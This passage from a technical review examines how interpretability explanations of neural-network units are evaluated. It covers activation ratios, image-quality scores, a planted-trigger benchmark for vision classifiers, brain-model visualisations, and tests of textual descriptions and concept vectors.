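activation ratio = activation for the prompt / activation for the strongest dataset text

The activation rank is the prompt's place among the 15 texts that activate the feature most strongly. The ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the strongest text, which makes features comparable even though activations tend to be much larger in later layers. If the three strongest texts activate a feature at 20, 18 and 17 and the prompt reaches 19, its ratio is 0.95 and its rank is 2. A prompt that falls below all 15 has rank 16.

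On 486 features, ADAPT found a more strongly activating prompt than GCG, a gradient-guided search, in 70% of cases. It beat EPO, which also rewards fluent text, in 79% and BEAST, which adds likely tokens without using gradients, in 84%. These comparisons are useful because searches over text often fail to find strongly activating prompts. GCG runs from the same starting prompt typically ended about 0.2 apart in activation ratio.

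A high ratio shows that the search worked, but not that the prompt explains the feature. One feature responds to words such as "bit" and "little". A ten-token jumble that ends in "little" might reach a ratio above 1, but a reader would have to consider nine irrelevant tokens and would not learn that "bit" also activates the feature. The ratio also depends on the dataset, because a small collection may contain no text that activates the feature very strongly.

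Cardoso and colleagues call the ratio "a mere proxy" for interpretability and compared it with human ratings. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For GCG's prompts, ratings correlated with activation ratios at 0.645, and most prompts with a ratio above 1 were easy to interpret. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's. A penalty for unnatural text hardly changed the ratings.

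The correlation is encouraging but may be somewhat inflated. Cardoso and colleagues added ten features to the sample because their ratios were above 1, which widened the range. The raters also saw an explanation of each feature and its strongest dataset examples before judging the prompts, so they could check each prompt for a pattern they already knew, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt.

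The ratio would be a poor guide for images, because the synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' experiments would score about 10 and the natural exemplars, which were more helpful, about 1. In text, even matching the best dataset example is difficult, which may be why success there more often means that the search has found the right words.

### Whether the scores agree

MACO and the 2017 method are the only pair that most of these scores cover. The last column gives the number of networks on which MACO did better.

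| Score | What earns a good score | Would a random photograph of the class do well? | MACO better than the 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Being close to one photograph of the class | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| FID, Fel and colleagues | Matching a set of photographs | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| FID, Görgün and colleagues, ResNet-50's features | Matching a set of photographs | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| FID, Görgün and colleagues, own features | Matching a set of photographs | Yes | 2 of 5 |
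| Transferability | Recognition by other classifiers | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Accuracy | Recognition by the same classifier | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| CLIP accuracy | Recognition by CLIP | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| AUC | Activating a hidden unit more than its top photographs do | No | 0 of 1 |
| Activation similarity | Activating earlier layers as photographs do | Yes | Not compared |

MACO mostly does better on the scores that reward recognisable images. The 2017 method does better on AUC, which depends only on the unit's activation, although that result concerns hidden units in a single network. The agreement among the scores in the upper rows is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a method that makes its pictures look more like photographs of the class will tend to improve on all of them at once.

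These scores can rank closer competitors differently. On ResNet-50, DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL (36 against 59) but less than half its CLIP accuracy (30% against 67%). DeepInversion's scores also depend on how many images it produces at once. When it produces one image at a time instead of 64, its FID rises to 124 and its CLIP accuracy falls to 5%, while its accuracy on ResNet-50 stays at 100%.

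Two simple baselines would make such comparisons easier to interpret. If random photographs of the class beat every synthetic image on a score, that score mainly measures realism. For hidden units, comparing synthetic images with the photographs that activate a unit most would show whether the synthetic images offer anything that a dataset search doesn't.

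## Tests where the right answer is known

A researcher can make sure she knows the right answer by building a property into a network, then checking whether an explanation reveals it. For example, she can train a classifier to label any photograph that contains a smiley emoji a bullfrog. If a picture of the "bullfrog" unit shows only frogs, it misses the emoji, which she knows raises the "bullfrog" score. A random photograph of a bullfrog would do well on most of the computed scores but fail this test.

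Security researchers call such a planted fault a trojan or backdoor, and the feature that sets it off a trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) used triggers to test heat maps. In one example, a heat map correctly marked the harvester in an ordinary photograph. Adding a yellow square to the bottom right-hand corner made the network give a wrong answer, but the heat map marked some hay instead of the square. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to synthesised images.

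### Twelve planted faults

Casper and colleagues altered a small share of ImageNet's training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the result for two more passes. This planted 12 faults, each of which makes the network give one particular wrong answer, the target class. There are four faults of each type:

- **Patch faults** respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph, such as the emoji. The triggers worked on 92% to 98% of test photographs.
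- **Style faults** respond to a photograph redrawn in a texture such as jaguar fur or jellybeans. They worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- **Natural-feature faults** respond to an object that happens to be in the photograph. A fork, for instance, makes the network answer "cicada". They worked 31% to 43% of the time.

Half of the patch and style faults work only on photographs of one class. For example, a strawberry makes the network classify a red wolf as a goose, but doesn't have this effect with other animals. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

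Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heat-map methods on the patch faults. They gave each method 100 photographs that contained a trigger and measured how well the heat map's values correlated with the trigger's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the photograph and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector on both networks.

Casper and colleagues conclude that image-synthesis methods "do more with less", because they don't need photographs that contain the trigger. But the comparison is indirect, because people judged the synthesised images in a multiple-choice test and didn't see the heat maps.

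### Which images revealed the triggers

The experiment covered seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones:

- Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two maximised the target class's output unit. The other two maximised ten neurons in the second-last layer, chosen because doubling their activations raised the target class's score the most. Within each pair, one version adjusted the image's frequencies, as in Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and the other adjusted a small network that draws the image (a CPPN).
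- TABOR, a security tool, searches for a trigger with penalties on its size.
- The adversarial patch method searches for a patch that produces the target class when pasted into photographs.
- RFLA-Perturb does the same but builds the patch with an image generator, adjusting the generator's internal activations. RFLA-Gen, one of the new methods, retrains the generator instead.
- SNAFUE, the other new method, looks for natural images that the network represents much as it represents the synthetic patches. It keeps the ones that fool the network most.

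For each fault, 100 people saw ten images from one method and chose which of eight options the images resembled. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the faults of each type.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
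| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Hidden neurons, frequencies | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target unit, frequencies | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Hidden neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target unit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

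RFLA-Perturb did best of the single methods, but its lead over the CPPN images of the target unit is uncertain. The lead averages 10 points, with a standard error of about 10 points across only 12 faults. Without the sandwich and doughnut faults, the two methods are about level. The patch-based methods also had an advantage on the faults that work only on one class, because they ran their searches on photographs of that class, whereas feature visualisation uses no photographs.

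The two rows for the target unit are the most informative about feature visualisation. Both searches maximised the same output units, yet people identified the smiley emoji 97% of the time from the CPPN images and 12% of the time from the frequency-based ones. Olah and colleagues had left open whether the parameterisation affects which peak the search reaches. These results suggest that it does, although differences in settings may also have contributed.

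The frequency-based images scored no better than guessing, although images of this kind helped people in the photograph task. The two results are compatible because an image full of froglike texture would help someone pick out a photograph of a bullfrog but wouldn't tell them about the emoji.

Images of hidden neurons did worse than images of the target unit when the search used a CPPN. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually recognise a trigger, and that pictures of single neurons add distracting features. Another cause is that the standard software sometimes failed to produce any image of a hidden neuron, so people saw a plain grey one.

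### What the multiple-choice scores hide

People sometimes chose the right option for the wrong reason. TABOR scored 45% on the jellybean style, although its images essentially looked like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. Other images led people to wrong options. Only 1% of people identified the fork from RFLA-Gen's images, far below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while 98% identified it from RFLA-Perturb's. A control group shown images from the network before the faults were planted would have revealed how often people pick each option anyway.

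For every patch and natural-feature fault, at least 69% of people found the trigger with the best method for that fault. This is of limited use because a person who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to trust. With RFLA-Gen's images alone, 69% of people found the strawberry trigger, but only 35% did when they also saw images from the other eight methods. Across all 12 faults, people did only slightly better with the combined images than with RFLA-Perturb's alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

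Like natural exemplars, SNAFUE's natural images can have several features in common, making it impossible to tell by looking which of them matter. In one set, brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass all recurred. SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is among the images it searches. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to those images, only two appeared among its ten best results.

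They also tried CLIP as an automated judge, measuring how confidently it matched the images with the right option. Its average confidence ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the method, so it did much worse than people with the better methods. DreamSim did better in the photograph task, where it only had to compare photographs with photographs.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the score of 49%, which in the 2023 results belonged to all nine methods together. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four featured entries. The organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, ranks them in this order:

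1. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of RFLA-Gen. It penalises patches that resemble the target class and looks for classes that the faulty network confuses more than a clean one does.
2. Moore and colleagues synthesised a trigger, had CLIP describe it in words, and used a diffusion model to redraw it more realistically.
3. Nicolson submitted words instead of images. His method, TextCAVs, turns a word into a concept vector and measures how sensitive the target class is to it.
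4. Tagade and Rumbelow submitted the entry closest to ordinary feature visualisation. They optimised pixels directly, with few constraints and a term that makes the images differ.

In a second challenge, entrants had to identify the triggers of four secret natural-feature faults using any method. Nguyen also entered this challenge, using SNAFUE.

| Entry | Spoon (target: lawn mower) | Carrot (target: drum) | Chair (target: coho salmon) | Potted plant (target: punching bag) |
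|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

These are good results, since the entrants had no list of options to choose from. Both entries with four correct answers compared the faulty network with a clean one, which is a sensible way to find a planted fault. But this method wouldn't work for a flaw learned in ordinary training, because no clean version would exist.

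Some of the wrong answers may be accurate descriptions of the network. A classifier could easily associate boxing gloves with punching bags, and barrels look like drums. Tagade and Rumbelow had this problem when they maximised the class score, because the ordinary features of the class tended to hide the trigger. They changed the objective, but the tendency was still visible. Yun and Moore and their colleagues discouraged images that resemble the target class. This helps with finding faults, but it also removes most of what a faithful picture of the class unit would show.

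No entry solved the style faults. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be unable to depict style triggers, or that people may be unable to recognise them.

### Pictures from a model of the brain

Neuroscience provides another set of known answers, because researchers have long established what some brain regions respond to. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model from Meta. TRIBE v2 uses the internal activations of a video network to predict the responses a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. Its training included no labels for which regions respond most to faces or edges.

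The search maximised the predicted activation of one region relative to the rest:

objective = (mean over the region) − (mean over all other points) − 0.001 · ‖S‖²

S is the list of the image's frequency coefficients. The second term is needed because many images raise the predictions for several regions at once. Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each of seven regions, with 3,000 steps per run, which gave 35 greyscale images. As a baseline, they measured the predicted response to five images of random noise per region. The last two columns describe the run with the highest activation.

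| Region | Known preference | What Bladon and Bent saw | Activation | Gain over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 | 0.179 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much the same, with more junctions | 0.138 | 0.143 |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Larger patterns | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, patches of colour | Curves two to three times as large as V1's | 0.292 | 0.248 |
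| MT | Motion | Streaks, as in a photograph of something moving | 0.490 | 0.700 |
| FFA | Faces | Eyes, noses and jaws | 0.339 | 0.359 |
| PPA | Scenes and buildings | Straight parallel lines | 0.266 | 0.237 |

The face region is the clearest success. The result for the motion region is more surprising, because the search could produce only still images. Bladon and Bent point out that still photographs implying motion activate this region in people too. They don't count the parallel lines as a picture of a scene, and they acknowledge V1's and V2's images are sometimes hard to tell apart.

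The activations show how much the early visual regions overlap. The image for V3 activated V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179), and the image for V2 activated V1 slightly more than V2. The predicted response to the face image was about four times the response to a real photograph of a face (0.339 against 0.080), though Bladon and Bent tried only one photograph. They warn that such extreme images may exploit quirks of the model.

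Bladon and Bent judged the agreement themselves by looking at the images, and they knew which region each one belonged to. Someone who expects motion may well see it in streaks. They also replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced, and they compared different settings mainly by the results for the face region. A stricter test would ask people who don't know the regions to match each of the 35 original images to one of the seven descriptions, which they would get right one time in seven by guessing.

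The right answer is less certain here than it is for planted faults. Casper and colleagues checked that the emoji makes their network output "bullfrog", but the known preferences in the table belong to the brain, and TRIBE v2 may not have learned all of them. If an image for the scene region doesn't look like a scene, the model may have learned the wrong preference or the search may have depicted the right one badly. Bladon and Bent assume the method is reliable and use the images to assess the model. An image that matches is some evidence for both the model and the method, since a faulty method would be unlikely to produce faces for the face region by accident.

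### From planted faults to ordinary units

The planted-fault benchmark measures how well a method's images help people with a practical task, naming the trigger. But this task is easier than real debugging in some ways. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted associations strongly. The images are also for a class known to have a fault, whereas a developer with 1,000 classes doesn't know where to look. Nobody tested whether people would see faults in the images for classes that have none.

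Strength alone doesn't decide how easy a fault is to find, however. The natural-feature triggers worked least often, but RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE revealed them best. The style triggers almost always worked, and hardly anyone found them. A spoon or a sandwich may simply be easier to draw and recognise than a texture spread over a whole image. (The options for natural features were also words, while the others were pictures.)

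Planted faults are also odder than most things a network learns. Forks have nothing to do with cicadas, so a fork stands out in a picture of the "cicada" unit. The snow behind a husky belongs in the scene, so a person could see it in a picture without suspecting that the network relies on it.

Feature visualisation's low scores are weak evidence that its pictures are unfaithful. A picture of frogs correctly shows part of what raises the "bullfrog" score, even though it leaves out the emoji. Casper and colleagues similarly write that failure on the benchmark may not be strong evidence against a method's value.

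High scores would reveal little about pictures of ordinary hidden units either. The faults link a trigger to an output class, which already has a label. When Casper and colleagues visualised hidden neurons, they tested whether the pictures revealed the trigger, not whether each picture showed what its neuron detects. To test that, a researcher would have to make a hidden unit detect something known, for instance by training one neuron to respond to forks and checking that it does. Even then, the result might not apply to polysemantic neurons.

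## How textual descriptions and concept vectors are scored

A description in words is easier to test than a picture because it states what a unit detects. If the description is "coffee mugs", photographs of coffee mugs should activate the unit strongly and most other photographs should not. Almost anyone can judge whether a photograph shows a coffee mug, and researchers can collect or generate as many examples as they need. They can't test a synthetic image full of curved edges and brown patches this way until somebody decides what it shows.

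### Testing a description with generated images

A free-text description may name something that no labelled dataset contains. Kopf and colleagues therefore designed CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, to make its own test images. For "coffee mug", it works like this:

1. A text-to-image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produces 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of coffee mug".
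2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the researcher records the unit's activation for each one.
3. She compares the two sets of activations.

For the comparison, Kopf and colleagues use the two measures that Görgün and colleagues later borrowed for synthetic images. Let A₁ contain the m activations for generated images and A₀ the n activations for control photographs. Then

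AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n · m), where a comes from A₀ and b from A₁

MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / s₀

MAD stands for mean activation difference, and s₀ is the standard deviation of the control activations. An unrelated description should have an AUC of about 0.5.

Suppose three generated images have activations of 5, 8 and 9, and four control photographs have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Pairing each generated image with each control gives 12 pairs. The 8 and the 9 each exceed all four control activations, and the 5 exceeds three of them, so AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The means are 7.33 and 3, and s₀ is 2.16, so MAD is about 2.0. If the 9 were 90, AUC would stay the same but MAD would rise to 14.5.

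Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on 50 output units in each of four networks, using output units because the class label is a correct description of each one. The true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated images activated these units about as strongly as photographs of the same class, or slightly more.

CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one. This is a fairly easy test, because "coffee mug" and a random class usually have little in common. It doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish "coffee mug" from "white mug" or "crockery".

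### Which descriptions score well

Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods on hidden units. MILAN writes a caption for the image regions that activate a unit most. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose a description from 20,000 common words and the dataset's class labels. INVERT chooses the label whose photographs the unit separates best from other photographs. They tested 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Each cell gives the results for MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, in that order.

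| Network (training data) | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 3.85 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 / 0.95 / 0.96 | −0.08 / 4.98 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 / 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.12 / 1.29 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 / 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 4.59 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 / 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 2.52 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 1.11 / 3.73 / 3.54 |

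MILAN comes last throughout, but the order of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect depends on the measure. INVERT has the highest AUC on four networks and ties for it on a fifth, while CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD on five. Three of INVERT's four leads in AUC are 0.03 or less, and with 50 units, differences that small could be due to chance. Kopf and colleagues also acknowledge that INVERT may have an advantage because it selects its labels by maximising AUC, although it does so on labelled photographs.

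MILAN's low scores are partly due to the image generator. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a generator can't illustrate reliably, so even a correct description might score poorly. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good description should be understandable to people. This is a fair objection to "similar patterns" but not to "white areas", which people understand easily.

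The same difficulty affects early layers. In ResNet18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers, and this pattern was clearer for MAD than for AUC. Units in these layers tend to respond to edges, colours and textures, which are hard to describe and hard to generate in an image without adding an object. We can't tell how much of the decline comes from worse descriptions and how much from unsuitable test images.

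Results also depend on the prompt used to generate the images. Generated images of objects resembled real ones most when the prompt asked for a close-up, while "photo of" worked best for scenes. Kopf and colleagues therefore used a different prompt for networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. A fourth method, FALCON, scored close to 0.5 in the ResNet18 test. FALCON normally describes only units that pass two thresholds, but the researchers removed the thresholds to get enough units for a random sample, which may have lowered its score.

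### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A description can be related to what a unit detects and still be wrong. For a unit that responds to all cats, "black cat" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that most descriptions that fail do so in ways closely related to one of these two errors, and they test which scores can detect them.

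One paper put the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into a common form. For a given set of inputs, one list, a, contains the unit's activations, and another list, c, records whether the description applies to each input. The studies obtain c from different sources, such as people, labelled datasets, another model or the prompts used to generate images, and they use different formulas to compare a with c.

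In one example, the inputs are six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of activating images that match the description. Precision is the share of matching images that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) combines the two and is perfect only if both are.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
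|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that activates for all pets and nothing else, the description "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but only "pet" has a perfect IoU. In a common kind of user study, people see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether a description fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet" despite being too broad.

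Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test takes the correct description of a unit and randomly deletes half of the labels in c, which simulates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until the description applies to twice as many inputs, which simulates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations where the unit matches the concept perfectly.

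| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall), IoU |
| Fail only the Missing Labels Test | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, CoSy's AUC, MAD |
| Fail only the Extra Labels Test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC with the unit and the description in swapped roles, correlation on a sample with many top-activating inputs |
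| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |
| Unclear | WPMI (the quantity that MILAN maximises), inverse AUPRC |

In real networks, deleting half the labels lowered CoSy's AUC for only 53% of units and MAD for 60%, compared with 99% for correlation.

AUC and the difference in mean activation barely fall when a description is too narrow, mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 photographs show cats, five of them black, and a unit outputs 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else. The description "cat" has an AUC of 1. For "black cat", the other five cats join the control photographs, so each black cat's activation exceeds 9,990 of 9,995 control activations, and AUC falls only to 0.9995. The difference in mean activation also hardly changes, because black cats activate the unit as strongly as other cats do. IoU, however, falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation falls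 from 1 to 0.71.

Replacing CoSy's formula alone wouldn't solve this. A researcher who generates images of black cats knows what those images show, but not which control photographs also show black cats, and she needs both to calculate IoU or correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody should rely only on tests with generated images. Polysemantic units make the problem worse. For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, the description "cat" could have an AUC close to 1 although it leaves out foxes and cars.

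The researchers also used units whose function they knew to test how well each score ranks correct pairs of units and descriptions above incorrect ones. Out of a perfect 1, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 both 0.81. CoSy's AUC reached 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. These results mostly support the sanity checks. Precision failed one of the checks but still reached 0.80, so a score that fails may still be useful for choosing between unrelated labels.

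Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the five scores that pass, with some reservations about cosine similarity because it depends strongly on a unit's average activation. Correlation passes when inputs are sampled uniformly at random, but fails when half of them are drawn from the inputs that activate the unit most, a common practice in research on language models. Oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall.

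### Whether the scores agree in practice

Work from 2026 still relies on CoSy's measures. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) adds a correlation test because AUC and MAD do not pass all the sanity checks. In the LINE method, a language model proposes a label for a unit, and an image generator produces five images from that label. The unit's average activation for these images guides the next proposal. After ten rounds and a summary step, the method returns the label with the highest average activation. For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting".

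For the correlation test, SigLIP scores how well each validation photograph matches the label, and the researchers correlate these scores with the unit's activations. The test uses no generated images. The table gives averages over six combinations of network and training data, with 100 units each. DnD is an older method that also uses a language model.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
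| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE without the search (best starting label) | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE, three best labels joined | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, up to three labels combined | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.051 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE beats the other single-label methods on all three measures, but the measures rank the rest differently. DnD has the lowest AUC of these methods but the second-highest correlation, and its correlation is higher than LINE's on both networks trained on scenes. A software bug affected DnD's results on two of the six networks. INVERT with three labels has a slightly higher correlation than LINE with one, but a clearly lower AUC. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that AUC and MAD were only weakly related to correlation across single units.

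LINE's search raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but hardly changed the average correlation. On three of the six networks, the best starting label had a higher correlation than the final one. LINE searches for labels whose generated images activate the unit strongly, which is close to what AUC and MAD measure. Improvement on those two metrics is therefore weaker evidence of better labels than it appears.

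Joining three labels raised AUC by only 0.01 but raised the correlation by about half. We would expect this if single labels are often too narrow and AUC can't show it. Zaigrajew and colleagues still prefer single labels, because joined ones can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

All the correlations are very low. Even at 0.072, the label accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in activation. But SigLIP's similarity predicts activation only crudely, so a correct label might not score much higher. Testing the true labels of output units the same way would show how high a correct label can score.

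LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, which could favour LINE. When the researchers switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its correlation from 0.047 to 0.046. The shared generator raises LINE's scores slightly but doesn't explain its lead. The choice of vocabulary also affects scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the class labels that Kopf and colleagues had added to the other methods' word lists. INVERT's AUC on ResNet18 was then 0.85 instead of 0.93, although the two studies tested different random units.

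A more direct test of some labels used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the matching unit almost to zero. A match between labels and activations is weaker evidence that the object causes the activation. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so a person has to check the edited photographs.

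### Descriptions obtained by steering

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoder features by steering a vision-language model. They give the model a blank white image, add a feature's direction to the activations inside its vision encoder, and ask what it sees. They compare this with the usual approach of showing the model the five photographs that activate the feature most. They also combine the two by steering the model while it looks at those photographs.

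They use four scores:

- **IoU** measures the overlap between the part of a photograph where the feature is active and the part that a segmentation model marks as matching the description.
- **AUROC** is CoSy's AUC, with random test photographs as the control set.
- **Synthetic activation** is the feature's average activation for images generated from the description.
- **CLIP score** measures how well the description matches the active parts of photographs.

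The results below are for a middle layer of the vision encoder in Google's Gemma 3 model. The photographs either had their inactive parts covered or had a heat map on top showing where the feature was active.

| Method | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Photographs, inactive parts covered | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
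| Photographs with heat maps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Steering and covered photographs | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Steering and photographs with heat maps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

Adding steering improves all four scores, whether the photographs have heat maps or have their inactive parts covered. Heat maps lead to better AUROC and synthetic activation scores, while covering the inactive parts leads to better IoU and CLIP scores. Steering alone ties for second on IoU and comes last on AUROC.

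One example suggests why. The model described a feature as a bird perched on a branch among blossoms when it used the photographs, but as a dense cluster of thin branches with steering. If the feature responds to branches, a generator prompted for a perched bird will still draw a branch, which activates the feature and produces a good AUROC. A segmentation model prompted for the bird will mark the bird instead of the branches, so IoU will be low. Generated images therefore have the same weakness as natural exemplars, because they also include the things that usually accompany an object.

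Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which IoU differed most between steering and photographs. Given photographs with heat maps, the model described 125 of these features as animals when steering suggested part of the background. Covering the inactive parts of the photographs reduced the number to 23. The researchers selected these features for their large differences, so the error is probably less common among features in general.

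IoU can't detect every error in this study either. The researchers calculate it only on the photographs that activate a feature most, so a description's score doesn't drop if it also fits thousands of photographs that don't activate the feature. The CLIP score has the same limitation, and AUROC failed the Missing Labels Test. The combined method's lead on all four measures is still informative, because its descriptions are unlikely to have become both narrower and broader at once.

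### Concept vectors and spurious correlations

To score a concept vector, a researcher checks whether a direction in a layer's activations represents a given concept, such as "horse". She usually finds the direction by training a linear classifier, or probe, on the layer's activations z for photographs with and without horses. The probe classifies a photograph as "horse" if v · z + b > 0, where v is the concept vector and b is a constant. Researchers often treat the probe's accuracy as evidence that v represents horses, although a probe that detects grass could also be fairly accurate, because most photographs of horses show grass.

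*Probing the Probes* describes an experiment on how well a probe can perform using such correlations. For each of 148 kinds of object, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on ResNet50 activations from 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe without any labelled examples of the object. It learned to distinguish photographs that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object from other photographs without it.

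The ordinary probes classified 81% of new photographs correctly and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

This shows that accuracy alone is poor evidence that a vector represents the intended concept, but not that the ordinary probes had learned mostly background. The first probe selected the false positives, so the second was partly trained to reproduce the first's outputs, and some similarity between their vectors was inevitable. Some false positives may also have shared real features with the object. A cow, for example, has legs and a coat like a horse's, so a second probe trained on cows would recognise some horses for reasons unrelated to grass.

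The researchers propose several measures to supplement accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace the backgrounds with random ones. The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from the object itself:

S = (1/N) · Σ (positive contributions inside the object) / (all positive contributions)

If the positive contributions in a photograph of a horse add up to 10 and only 2 come from the horse, that photograph contributes 0.2 to the average. Robustness measures how little a change to the photograph moves its activations along the concept vector:

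R = 1 − (1/N) · Σ |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v has length 1, and Δz is the change in the layer's activations when someone flips the photograph, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background. None of these edits should affect whether the photograph shows a horse.

| How the researchers obtained the vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
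| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary probe, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference between average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Probe trained to match object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Outline probe, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The outline probes have the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy. Choosing a vector by its ordinary accuracy could therefore favour one that depends more on the background. Still, no method is right much more than 60% of the time on random backgrounds. Part of the drop may occur because an object pasted onto a random background makes an unusual image, which could disturb even a probe that doesn't rely on the background.

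The outline probes' lead on the segmentation score is expected, because training on outlines is close to optimising that score. A vector can also score high on robustness by chance. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997, higher than every vector in the last column. The robustness score is therefore useful only for a vector already shown to detect the concept.

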